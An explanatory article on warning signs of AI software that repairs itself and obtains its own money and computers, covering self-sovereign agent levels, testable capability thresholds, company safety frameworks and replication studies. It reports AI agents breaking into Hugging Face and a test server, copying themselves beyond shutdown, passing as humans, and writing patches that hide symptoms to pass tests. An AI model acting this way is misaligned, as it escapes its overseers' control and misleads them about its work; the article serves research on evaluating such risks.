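# Warning signs of an AI operating system that can patch itself and acquire its own power

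## The four warning signs and the system they describe

In debates about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), a warning sign is an observable capability or event that people agree in advance to treat as a reason for more concern. Sceptics name such signs to say what would change their minds. Four of them come up often:

1. Software maintains itself: it finds faults in the programs it runs on, repairs them and puts the repairs into service without human action.
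2. A system obtains its own money, computers and electricity, enough to keep running without a human sponsor.
3. A machine passes as a human with the people it deals with.
4. A machine replaces professionals such as lawyers, accountants or doctors.

No single author proposed all four signs, but together they describe one software system that runs continuously, operates computers, repairs itself and obtains what it needs. For example, a program on a rented server might keep the books for forty small firms whose owners think they have hired a freelancer named Dana. Their fees would pay the server's rent, which includes electricity. If someone found a security hole in the database software, the program would install a repaired version overnight. The bookkeeping would continue even if the program's maker lost interest or died.

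A cruder version of this picture reached American television in November 2026, after a week of failures at banks, at Microsoft and in air traffic control. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, suggested that the cause might be a program that writes code and "self-fixes itself", according to Edwards (2026) in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*. Mullin got the theory from a technology contact he would not name, IBTimes UK reported in *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026). Transport officials blamed the grounded flights on an upgrade to an ageing network, and Microsoft ruled out AI agents. Sources on Wall Street and at the National Security Agency told Congress that AI models were finding serious security holes and that organisations had installed more patches at once than their systems could handle, according to Tangermann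 (2026) in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, also described IT teams rushing to close holes that AI had found. In this account, people deployed the fixes for the holes AI found, whereas self-maintaining software would have to do the whole job itself.

### Etzioni's canaries

The best-known earlier list of warning signs is Oren Etzioni's. In 2020 Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had tired of speculation about superintelligence and published an article in MIT Technology Review titled "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". (*Response to Oren Etzioni*, a critic's reply on LessWrong, reprints it in full.) He picked four new capabilities that would warn of human-level AI, as a collapsing canary once warned miners of gas.

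He found a program that frames its own learning problems the most interesting sign. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he explained that engineers chose what a system should learn, labelled the data and defined success, while the machine did only the "last mile" of statistics. He compared machine learning to baby penguins, which eat fish that their parents caught. This warning sign seems to be getting closer. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research. Wang therefore still placed the event in the future, though not far off.

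The next warning sign is self-driving cars, though Etzioni would count only human-level driving. The cars can fairly claim to have reached that level on city streets. Waymo says it gives more than half a million robotaxi rides a week and that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. But *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) also reports that California barred the driverless cars from freeways on November 11, after several of them entered an active construction closure, and that remote staff still step in when a car has trouble. Experts in the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) warn that the safety data reflect limited operating conditions.

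AI doctors have made a smaller start. Utah lets an app prescribe eight acne creams and gels without a doctor, and physicians will eventually check as few as a tenth of the prescriptions, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A chatbot there also renews existing prescriptions, but the state's medical board wants that pilot halted, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). Prescribing acne treatments is a small part of the job Etzioni describes for an AI doctor, which includes interviewing patients, considering complications and consulting colleagues.

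Etzioni's remaining canary was a limited Turing test. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine has reached human level when people who converse with it cannot tell it from a person. Etzioni thought the full test useless as an early warning, since a machine that passed would already have reached human level, and he suggested small versions instead. He told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that his trophy would not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa had no answer. He wrote that a substantive dialogue on a rich topic would be a canary. AI systems can now hold such dialogues. Common Dreams' report also mentions a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic who says he worked with its chatbot, Claude, on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has verified the proof, but the topic is rich enough to fit Etzioni's description.

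Etzioni himself has not become alarmed. He had expected ample time for precautions after a warning sign appeared. In early 2026, he described AI agents as "still tools" in GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom* and complained that they save an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on the next.

Etzioni's canaries measure how near AI has come to human intelligence, while the composite list is mostly about whether software can carry on without the people who run it. The difference matters most for the sign about passing as a human. John Etchemendy, who interviewed Etzioni for Stanford HAI, objected that programs do well on the Turing test through tricks such as changing the subject. Etzioni agreed that the test, as people usually run it, measures human gullibility. That makes it unfit for judging intelligence but relevant to the worry that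 software could talk its way into a job or a bank account.

### What there is to patch and to acquire

An operating system, in the literal sense, is software such as Windows, Linux or Android that starts when the machine starts, divides memory and processor time among other programs, and controls the disk, screen and network. These systems already patch themselves in a limited sense, as when a phone installs an update at night. This worries few people because engineers at the vendor found the fault, wrote the repair and approved it.

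The warning signs concern AI operating systems in the loose sense, meaning any standing layer of software through which an AI model runs other things. One example is ElizaOS, which, despite its name, needs an ordinary operating system underneath. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, lists ElizaOS among the frameworks for AI agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets. A self-repairing version of Linux would also count, but only if the machine made the repairs itself.

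An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. Vercept, a company that Etzioni co-founded, makes one that reads what is on a user's screen, finds the buttons and carries out the task. Any such agent runs on weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion of them. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. GPT-2 is an open-weight model because anyone can download its weights. OpenAI never published the weights of its successor, GPT-3, so that model is closed. A company can stop an agent that depends on its closed model by closing the account, but an agent that uses an open-weight model can take a copy of the weights with it.

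Around the model sits the harness, ordinary software that supplies tools, memory and instructions. In OpenClaw, a popular agent system, the harness turns a user's request into a long run of model calls, web searches and commands. Below it come the host software, the hardware and the electricity. "Patching itself" and "acquiring its own power" mean something different at each level:

| Layer | What patching involves | What acquiring involves |
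|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, which takes many processors | Downloading an open-weight model, or stealing a closed one |
| Harness | Editing ordinary code and instructions | Copying some files |
| Host software (operating system, databases, drivers) | Installing or writing updates | Downloading, often free of charge |
| Hardware | Replacing failed parts by hand | Renting or buying machines |
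| Electricity | Restoring a failed supply | Paying a utility, or a landlord who pays it |

An agent with the right permissions can rewrite its own harness with the same tools it uses for other programming. This is far short of improving its own weights, but reports of "self-modifying AI" may refer to either. Work on hardware requires physical labor, though a system with money might hire people to do it. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform on which agents can already pay people to do physical tasks.

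A system's "own power" can mean electricity or the means to act. Software on a rented server doesn't buy electricity separately because the rent includes it, so in the first sense the sign comes down to money, unless the system also controls a building or a generator. The second sense includes money too, along with accounts, permissions and influence over people. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from 2025, argues that worries about catastrophe often conflate this kind of power with capability. A system may be very capable and still have little power if people design its surroundings that way. The distinction is a good one, and it also explains why obtaining resources belongs on the list, because a system that earns and spends its own money uses its capability to gain power that nobody granted it.

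### The self-sovereign agent

The closest thing to a technical definition of the composite system comes from Qu and colleagues. A self-sovereign agent, in their sense, is a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It has four properties:

- Operational independence: it uses tools, runs programs and deals with online services without human oversight in real time.
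- Resource autonomy: it acquires, manages and spends enough funds, computing credits or paid services to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other infrastructure, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep performing as conditions change.

The paper arranges these into levels. At level 1, a sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, and can stop the agent by revoking the passwords. An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period covers what it spends on running the model, outside tools, cloud rental, transaction fees and failed attempts. It may have plenty of money by then, but the company that hosts it can still switch it off. At level 3, the agent starts new copies of itself faster than others take them down,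 so the host can no longer stop it this way. At level 4, it also proposes changes to its own code and strategies, tests them, deploys them and checks whether anything got worse. The paper describes such agents as a near-term possibility, but says today's agents typically depend on resources that a human operator provides.

The levels don't have to appear in that order. A company could run self-repairing software for years while paying all the software's bills, which would combine a level 4 ability with a level 1 arrangement. For this reason, it is better to assess each property separately when judging a claim.

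The popular list matches these properties unevenly. The sign about money, computers and electricity is almost word for word the property of resource autonomy. Self-maintenance falls under adaptive capability, which also includes changing business strategy, and a repair that restarts a crashed program serves persistence too. Passing as a human is not one of the self-sovereign agent's properties, but it lets an agent keep its online accounts and the income they bring. Online platforms check identities, set puzzles meant to stop machines, and may ban accounts that they identify as non-human.

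The popular signs don't list copying separately. This is odd, because in Qu and colleagues' scheme, copying is what prevents any one company from being able to shut the system down.

### Why replacing professionals is on the list

Of the four warning signs, the replacement of professionals fits the system worst. If a hospital replaced half its radiologists with software, that would be an upheaval for radiologists, but the software would still be level 1 because it would run on the hospital's machines and budget and stop when the hospital stopped it. An agent might also pay for its servers with income from spam without replacing any professionals.

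An agent that can do a professional's work could sell that work to support itself. Qu and colleagues list freelancing as one way for an agent to do this, with game development and architectural design among their examples. Etzioni included doctors for a different reason. A doctor's job mixes many abilities and often presents situations that nobody planned for, so a machine that could do all of it would have shown unusual breadth. People are also more likely to notice a machine doing a familiar job, such as accounting, than to read a server log.

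The word "replace" can refer to two different events. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in early 2026 that AI would fully automate most tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers within 12 to 18 months. *AI’s superintelligence gamble*, a newsletter essay, raises the question his interviewer should have asked, which is whether AI would be capable of those tasks or would actually be performing them across many businesses. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote from a leading machine-learning conference, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. That could be true even if Suleyman were right about capability, because firms take time to reorganise. A drop in the number of employed accountants would then be a late and unclear sign of what the software can do.

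### What a system can do and what it tends to do

The signs in this list are mainly about capability, which is what a system can do if it tries, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do unprompted. For example, a bank clerk who knows the vault code has the capability to rob the bank, but most clerks lack the propensity.

Even a fully self-sovereign agent could be obedient. Qu and colleagues assume that a developer sets the agent's goal, launches it and leaves it to run on its own, and that the agent never rewrites the goal. They worry that an agent that optimises for revenue may drift towards illegal work if that pays better than legal work, even though nobody designed it to.

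Capability and propensity can also differ in a real incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computer cluster running their own evaluation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. According to the summary of his argument in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the main things missing were a view of humans as obstacles to overcome and the ambition to take over completely. A test of hacking skill would not have found these gaps, because they are gaps in propensity.

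## Turning a warning sign into a threshold that can be tested

Naming a warning sign in advance makes a view of the future falsifiable, which is why Wood (2023), in *Agreement on AGI canary signals?*, recommended it. He asked people taking his survey on advanced AI which signs everyone could agree on. They suggested refusal of commands, power-seeking, hallucination and "the emergence of behavior that was not planned". One reader replied that almost all of this had already happened. Someone who disagreed could also have been right, because the answers did not specify how much unplanned behaviour would count, in which system or under what conditions.

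A capability threshold settles such questions before anyone runs a test. Writing one takes eight decisions:

1. Name the harm.
2. State the capability that would make the harm possible.
3. Fix the conditions: human help, permissions, budget and time.
4. Choose the tasks.
5. Choose the measure.
6. Set the level.
7. Set a lower level at which to act.
8. Name who tests, and how often.

The phrase "can patch itself" is a good example because it sounds clear but proves vague when someone tries to test it. The figures for it below are illustrations, not findings.

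### From the harm to the conditions

Setting a threshold starts with naming the harm, because the same capability can worry people for different reasons. A hospital that fears an automatic repair will crash its computers needs to know how often repairs break things. Someone who fears software that nobody can get rid of needs a different test. Abandoned software usually stops working because a security certificate expires, a disk fills up, an update to one program breaks another, or an intruder wipes the machine. A program that could repair such faults would keep running when other software would stop. Suppose, then, that the harm is a program that keeps running for a year after its owner stops maintaining it.

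The harm determines the relevant capability, which is self-maintenance. The program has to do every step itself, from finding a fault to putting the repair into service.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), from Fudan University in Shanghai, uses a carefully worded definition of self-replication that is a good example to follow. The system must autonomously create a running, separate copy of itself, with the same functions, on a device it has access to. "Running" rules out merely copying some files, "separate" rules out a copy that stops when the original does, and "same functions" rules out installing a different model.

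The conditions of a test can determine its result. Pan and colleagues gave their systems access to the target machine, while Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, required theirs to break in first. Both groups call the result self-replication. Generous conditions, such as wide permissions and a large budget, show what a determined operator could get out of a system, but they also produce some false alarms. Strict conditions are closer to ordinary use but may miss an ability that somebody else will find.

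Human help is the easiest condition to get wrong. A person who reports a fault or clicks "approve" has done part of the system's task, either finding the fault or deciding to deploy the fix. In the example, the system gets administrator rights on only one rented Linux server, ordinary internet access, $20 of model use per fault and 24 hours. Nobody sends it a message after the test starts.

### Tasks, measure and level

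Testers can examine component skills separately or make the system do the whole task. Component tests are cheaper and safer, and they show which step is holding a system back. They also detect progress earlier, since a system that can do seven of eight steps scores zero on the whole task. But they don't test whether the system can connect the steps. A system that succeeds at each of eight independent steps 90% of the time will complete all eight only 43% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families in RepliBench, a set of component tests for replication, but as Air and colleagues point out, the benchmark never tests the skills together in one run.

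Component tests can also underestimate a system. OpenAI and Google DeepMind concluded from tests of sub-tasks that their models posed little risk of replicating. Pan and colleagues then reported that 11 of 32 systems, built on models that rank lower on public leaderboards, could complete their version of the whole task. It makes sense to track progress with component tests but to test the whole chain before declaring a threshold crossed. So in the example, testers plant 100 faults, half in the harness and half in the host software, without telling the system about any of them. None of the faults has a published fix, because otherwise the system could pass by installing updates.

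The threshold could use the average success rate over single attempts or success in at least one of many attempts. RepliBench uses the second, "pass@10", which counts a task as done if any of ten attempts succeeds. A system that succeeds on only 7% of single attempts will pass about half the time on this measure. Pass@10 is still the right measure for some harms, such as self-copying, where a system can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth if nobody notices the failures. Self-maintenance should be measured by the average over single attempts, because a program that botches a repair to its own database may stop running and get no second attempt.

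Testers also have to decide which runs to count. Air and colleagues exclude runs in which the model refused the task, so one of their models has a success rate of 19% (9 of 47 runs) instead of 7% (9 of 124). Excluding refusals is correct for measuring capability, but someone predicting what the model will do in practice would want to include them.

The threshold should be based on the harm it is meant to warn of, rather than on a round number like 50%. Suppose a neglected server has one fault a month that would be fatal if nobody repaired it. A system that repairs half of such faults has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of lasting a year. The chance rises to 28% if it repairs 90% of them, and to 54% if it repairs 95%. So if the concern is that a program will more likely than not survive the year, the threshold should be about 95%.

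Testers could also set the threshold with a human baseline, by giving the same faults to experienced administrators and checking whether the system does as well. This is easier to explain to the public and helps catch faults that are impossible to repair. If the administrators repaired only 70 of the 100 faults, something would probably be wrong with the other 30. But matching an administrator doesn't show whether a system could last a year on a neglected server, so the human baseline is better for checking the tasks than for setting the threshold.

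### Acting early, and who does the testing

People should begin to act at a level below the threshold, because a system may cross the threshold between one test and the next, and safeguards take time to build. Suppose the threshold is repairing 95% of faults, and the share a system fails to repair halves every three months. A system that repairs 80% today would reach the threshold in six months. Acting at 80% would give people half a year to build safeguards, or less if progress speeds up.

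Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to put a number on such a margin. In 2023, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, mentioned a buffer equal to a sixfold scale-up. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques could not predict so far ahead with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead. A later version let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This standard is easier to meet than a sixfold buffer but much harder for an outsider to check.

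Testing more often catches a crossed threshold sooner but can leave less time to test well. Anthropic at first tested every three months. It finished one round three days late, judged that the delay had improved the tests, and lengthened the interval to six months. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

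People disagree more about who should do it. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, criticizes companies for writing their own thresholds, running their own tests, grading their own compliance and being able to change the rules at will. This criticism is accurate but incomplete, because a company's staff know its systems best and outsiders see only what the company shows them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research with access to confidential data and unreleased models. In exchange, Anthropic could redact non-public information from what METR published, although METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

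Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants a law under which government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. In the example, outside testers run the test every three months, and the system's maker doesn't see the faults beforehand. The finished threshold reads:

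> The system finds and repairs at least 95 of 100 planted faults on one rented Linux server and puts the fixes into service within 24 hours, with one attempt at each fault. It has administrator rights, $20 of model use per fault and no human help. Everything else on the server still works a day later.

This is much longer than "can patch itself" because people can reasonably disagree about what that phrase means. Suppose that Dana, the bookkeeping program from the opening example, repairs 97 of the 100 faults when an engineer reports each one and approves the repair. Left alone, it notices 58 of them and repairs 49. Dana can patch itself if the phrase means that it writes its own repairs, but not if it means that it needs nobody else. Both readings are correct English, so further tests of Dana wouldn't settle the disagreement. The finished threshold requires Dana to work without an engineer,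 because the harm concerns a server that no engineer is looking after, and Dana has not yet met it.

### Choosing which signs to watch

The procedure starts after somebody has picked a capability worth testing. Etzioni picked his canaries using his own judgment. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a three-step method for picking them collectively, starting from a feared or hoped-for event.

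First, researchers ask experts which limitations AI still has to overcome. They should ask each expert only about what that expert knows. A machine-learning researcher may have no special insight into the route to human-level AI, but can say where the methods they use every day fall short, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines lack. Each limitation then becomes a milestone. Next, the experts draw a causal map, in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first allows progress on the second. Finally, they pick out the canaries, which are the milestones with many outgoing arrows and the bottlenecks, meaning milestones that must be reached before something important can happen.

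One of Cremer and Whittlestone's two examples is voter manipulation. They would interview the people who run online political campaigns and fake accounts, because these people know what limits their influence. The interviews might reveal that targets leave a conversation once they notice they are talking to a bot. Experts in language technology, developmental linguistics and evolutionary biology would then map the skills a more convincing bot needs, and vote if they could not agree. Sentiment analysis, the detection of feelings in text, might turn out to be a canary.

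The other example is high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that performs like an average adult on the mental abilities that economically relevant tasks require. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields about what current methods lacked. From their answers, the two authors drew a map and found three candidates:

- Building abstract representations whose parts the system can separate and recombine, on which grammar, mathematical reasoning and the forming of concepts may depend.
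- Flexible memory, which may allow a system to keep learning and to revise old interpretations.
- Using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that they drew the second map by themselves, so it does not show what a group of experts would produce. They expect maps of such abstract events to be unreliable, and they worry that a good map might help researchers build the thing it warns about. Because missing a real warning would do more harm than monitoring a false one, they would set a low bar for calling something a canary. The method also assumes a time lag between the canary and what follows, and that lag could be very short if a single new model brought several of the abilities at once.

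The method selects what to watch but does not cover testing. "Flexible memory" is about as vague as "can patch itself" and would require the same eight decisions. The mapping is still valuable because it can expose gaps in a list. A map for a self-sustaining agent would probably have many arrows leading from access to other people's computers, whether rented or broken into, because copying, persistence and recovery from a shutdown all depend on that access. The popular list includes it only as part of obtaining resources.

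### How the frameworks word autonomy

One of the four thresholds in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. It has no numerical cutoff, and Anthropic instead has to argue that the risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this partly by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

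The fourth threshold, for automated research, is the most precise. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling of the rate of AI progress and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The baseline is the fastest sustained pace Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research, or the pace it would otherwise expect, if that is higher. Doubling means fitting two years' progress into one. In the policy's example, if a normal year makes training effectively nine times larger, a year at double the pace makes it 81 times larger, because the gains multiply.

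The February 2026 version spoke of compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that "progress" could mean either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified capabilities, which makes a large difference. Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model told METR that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, but even a sixth of it would be a doubling of productivity. For capabilities, METR estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2.

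CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called the figure uncertain. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious and found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed it.

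On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. A day earlier, its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since the documentation concerns a single model and the statement to investors concerns the direction of the company's research. The words "or expect" allow the threshold to be met by a forecast instead of a measurement. This builds in a margin, as a good threshold should, but the forecast is made by the company that the threshold is supposed to bind.

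Other frameworks set different thresholds. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) tracks self-improvement. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) had an autonomy level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware, which is very close to the composite system. Its 2025 versions focus on automated AI research and on reasoning that could defeat human oversight. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) includes loss of control among the risks that makers of the most advanced models must assess. The best-known red lines come from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in 2024.

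| Framework | Subject of the autonomy threshold | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Sabotage by trusted systems; automated AI research | No figure for sabotage; double the rate of progress for research |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Self-improvement | At the top level, a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Automated AI research; reasoning that could defeat oversight | For full automation, the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |
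| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Loss of control | Each company defines its own levels |
| Beijing red lines, 2024 | Copying or improving itself without human approval and help | Any ability to do so |

The Beijing wording is the strictest and the hardest to apply. An agent that edits its own harness has arguably improved itself, so many ordinary programming agents cross the threshold if the wording is read literally, but few if any do if improvement requires better weights. Anthropic's and OpenAI's research thresholds are easier to test, but they concern whether a system speeds up research, and a system could keep itself running on a stolen server for years without doing that.

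### What became of replication

Air and colleagues trace how these frameworks have come to give replication less weight. Anthropic's policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for its AI Safety Level 3 protections, a package of stronger security and controls on use. In October 2024, version 2.0 made it a checkpoint that did not require those protections. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped it from the thresholds, and it is absent from the July 2026 threshold table. OpenAI once counted "self-replication with minimal human instruction" as a critical risk, as Pan and colleagues note. Its 2025 framework moved replication from a tracked category to a research category, so a positive result no longer holds up a release.

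OpenAI tracks a capability only if, among other conditions, it can measure the capability and see a plausible path from it to severe harm. It studies others as research categories until they qualify. Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in 2026 on two grounds that bear on replication. It argued that AI was developing too fast for the company to specify in advance which tests would show that a risk threshold had been passed, and that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also expects sabotage in the near term to come mostly from AI systems working inside AI companies. Those systems have little need to escape to a rented server, because they already have the opportunity to influence how their successors are trained.

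The first of these grounds is weaker for replication than for most capabilities, because Pan and colleagues define it in one sentence and Air and colleagues count a copy as successful when it answers requests. The timing was also unfortunate. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as version 3.0, and it later broke into a test server and installed a working copy of another model in most of Air and colleagues' runs.

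Other critics object to the rewrite as a whole. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, said version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and supporting export controls. The list is evidence of good faith, but a company can stop making voluntary sacrifices when they become too great, and a commitment is meant to prevent that.

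The best argument for demoting replication is that copying alone harms nobody. To do harm, a copy also needs a purpose and somewhere to run, and an automatic trigger could impose expensive safeguards on a model that can do little with its copies. This is a reason to set a higher threshold, for instance by requiring that the copies also pay for their own servers or survive attempts to remove them, but it gives little reason to have no threshold.

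## Measuring whether an AI can maintain and repair its own software

A phone that updates itself overnight only installs a fix that engineers wrote, although many phones also keep the old version in case the new one fails to start. Self-maintaining software would also have to do the engineers' work of finding the fault and writing the fix.

The whole job has six steps:

| Step | Who does it in an ordinary update | How well AI systems do it |
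|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | People | Well for security holes; there is little evidence on full disks or expired certificates |
| Locate it | People | Well, if the program crashes near the fault |
| Write a fix | People | Quickly, but many fixes are wrong |
| Test the fix | People, with automatic tests | Automatically, though wrong fixes often pass |
| Deploy it | The machine | Automatically, where people allow it |
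| Undo it if it fails | The machine, from a saved copy | Unreliably, unless the system has special tools |

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Much of the evidence on the first four steps comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers planted 63 security flaws in real open-source programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark. A system scored points by producing an input that triggered a flaw, which usually crashed the program. It scored more points by submitting a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working.

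The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They patched 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the competition, counted 25, of which the systems patched 12.

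These totals combine the work of all seven systems, so no single system can have patched more than 68% of the planted flaws. The example threshold in the previous section requires 95%.

DARPA's figure of about $152 per task covers more than repairs. In Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task can be a patch, a demonstration of a flaw, a verdict on somebody else's bug report, or a bundle of these. The slides list total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. The language model spending comes to about $1,900 for each planted flaw patched. This overestimates the cost for one system, because seven teams often paid to solve the same problem and some of the money went on searches that found nothing. Even so, it is far above the $20 per fault that the example threshold allows.

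The competition was also easier than maintaining a neglected server. Each program came with ready-made entry points for fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program many altered inputs until one makes it fail. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, could trigger 34 of the 63 flaws. The patches went to a scoring computer rather than into service. After the final, DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities, Cybersecurity Dive reports. A patch to an open-source program normally has no effect until one of the program's maintainers accepts it, so people still controlled deployment.

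The most relevant result for self-maintenance was accidental. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through the final, after the third and fourth of its seven phases. The rules barred the teams from stepping in, and the logs record no further activity from either system. Much of the winner's lead came from the phases in which these two rivals were inactive. Another system produced more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. Wireshark was so large that building it could fill a system's disks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

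These systems' crashes show that skill at repairing other people's programs is a poor guide to whether a system can keep itself running. Dana, the bookkeeping program, could be excellent at patching its database and still crash because its disk is full. Nobody had designed the systems to repair themselves, though, so the crashes don't prove the systems were incapable of it.

### Fixes that pass their tests and are still wrong

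A system that works alone has to judge its own repairs, usually by running tests. Zhang and colleagues checked how far such tests can be trusted by giving the competition's flaws to two simpler agents, Claude Code (Anthropic's general programming agent) and one other, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two people then reviewed by hand every patch that passed all the automatic checks. They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%).

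Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent might limit the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. Other patches blocked one way of triggering a flaw but missed another. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Another removed an instruction that freed memory, so the program would slowly use more and more of it.

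To detect such damage, the example threshold requires that everything else on the server still work a day later. That would catch a broken login page but probably miss a slow memory leak. A tester who worries about a program lasting a year should let some servers run for weeks after the repairs.

Among the finalists, 84% of the winner's patches were correct, as were 79% of the runner-up's. Two other teams managed only 32% and 23%, mostly because their systems submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two programs. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against many crashing inputs, fuzz the program again after patching it, or have a language model criticise the patch. One team's patches were all correct, but its system filtered them strictly, and strict filtering leaves some faults unrepaired.

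Tests can also reject good repairs. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark of AI programming, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model passes if its change satisfies the tests that come with the problem. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured programming ability well. A model could therefore score well from memory or fail because of a faulty test. A test of self-maintenance avoids both flaws if it uses newly planted faults that human administrators have shown to be repairable.

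### Deploying a fix and taking it back

Deployment is technically the easiest step to automate. *It Rewrote Itself*, a hobbyist's account from March 2026, describes an agent that opened its own source code, made two internal functions available to other parts of the program and wrote 63 lines of tests. A second agent ran 236 tests, asked a language model to review the change and merged it into the official version. The whole process reportedly took 56 seconds, and no human touched a file. The change was trivial and the account is self-reported, but the same mechanism could have deployed a more important change. Most companies have a person approve such changes because they don't trust the tests, which is reasonable given how many wrong patches pass them.

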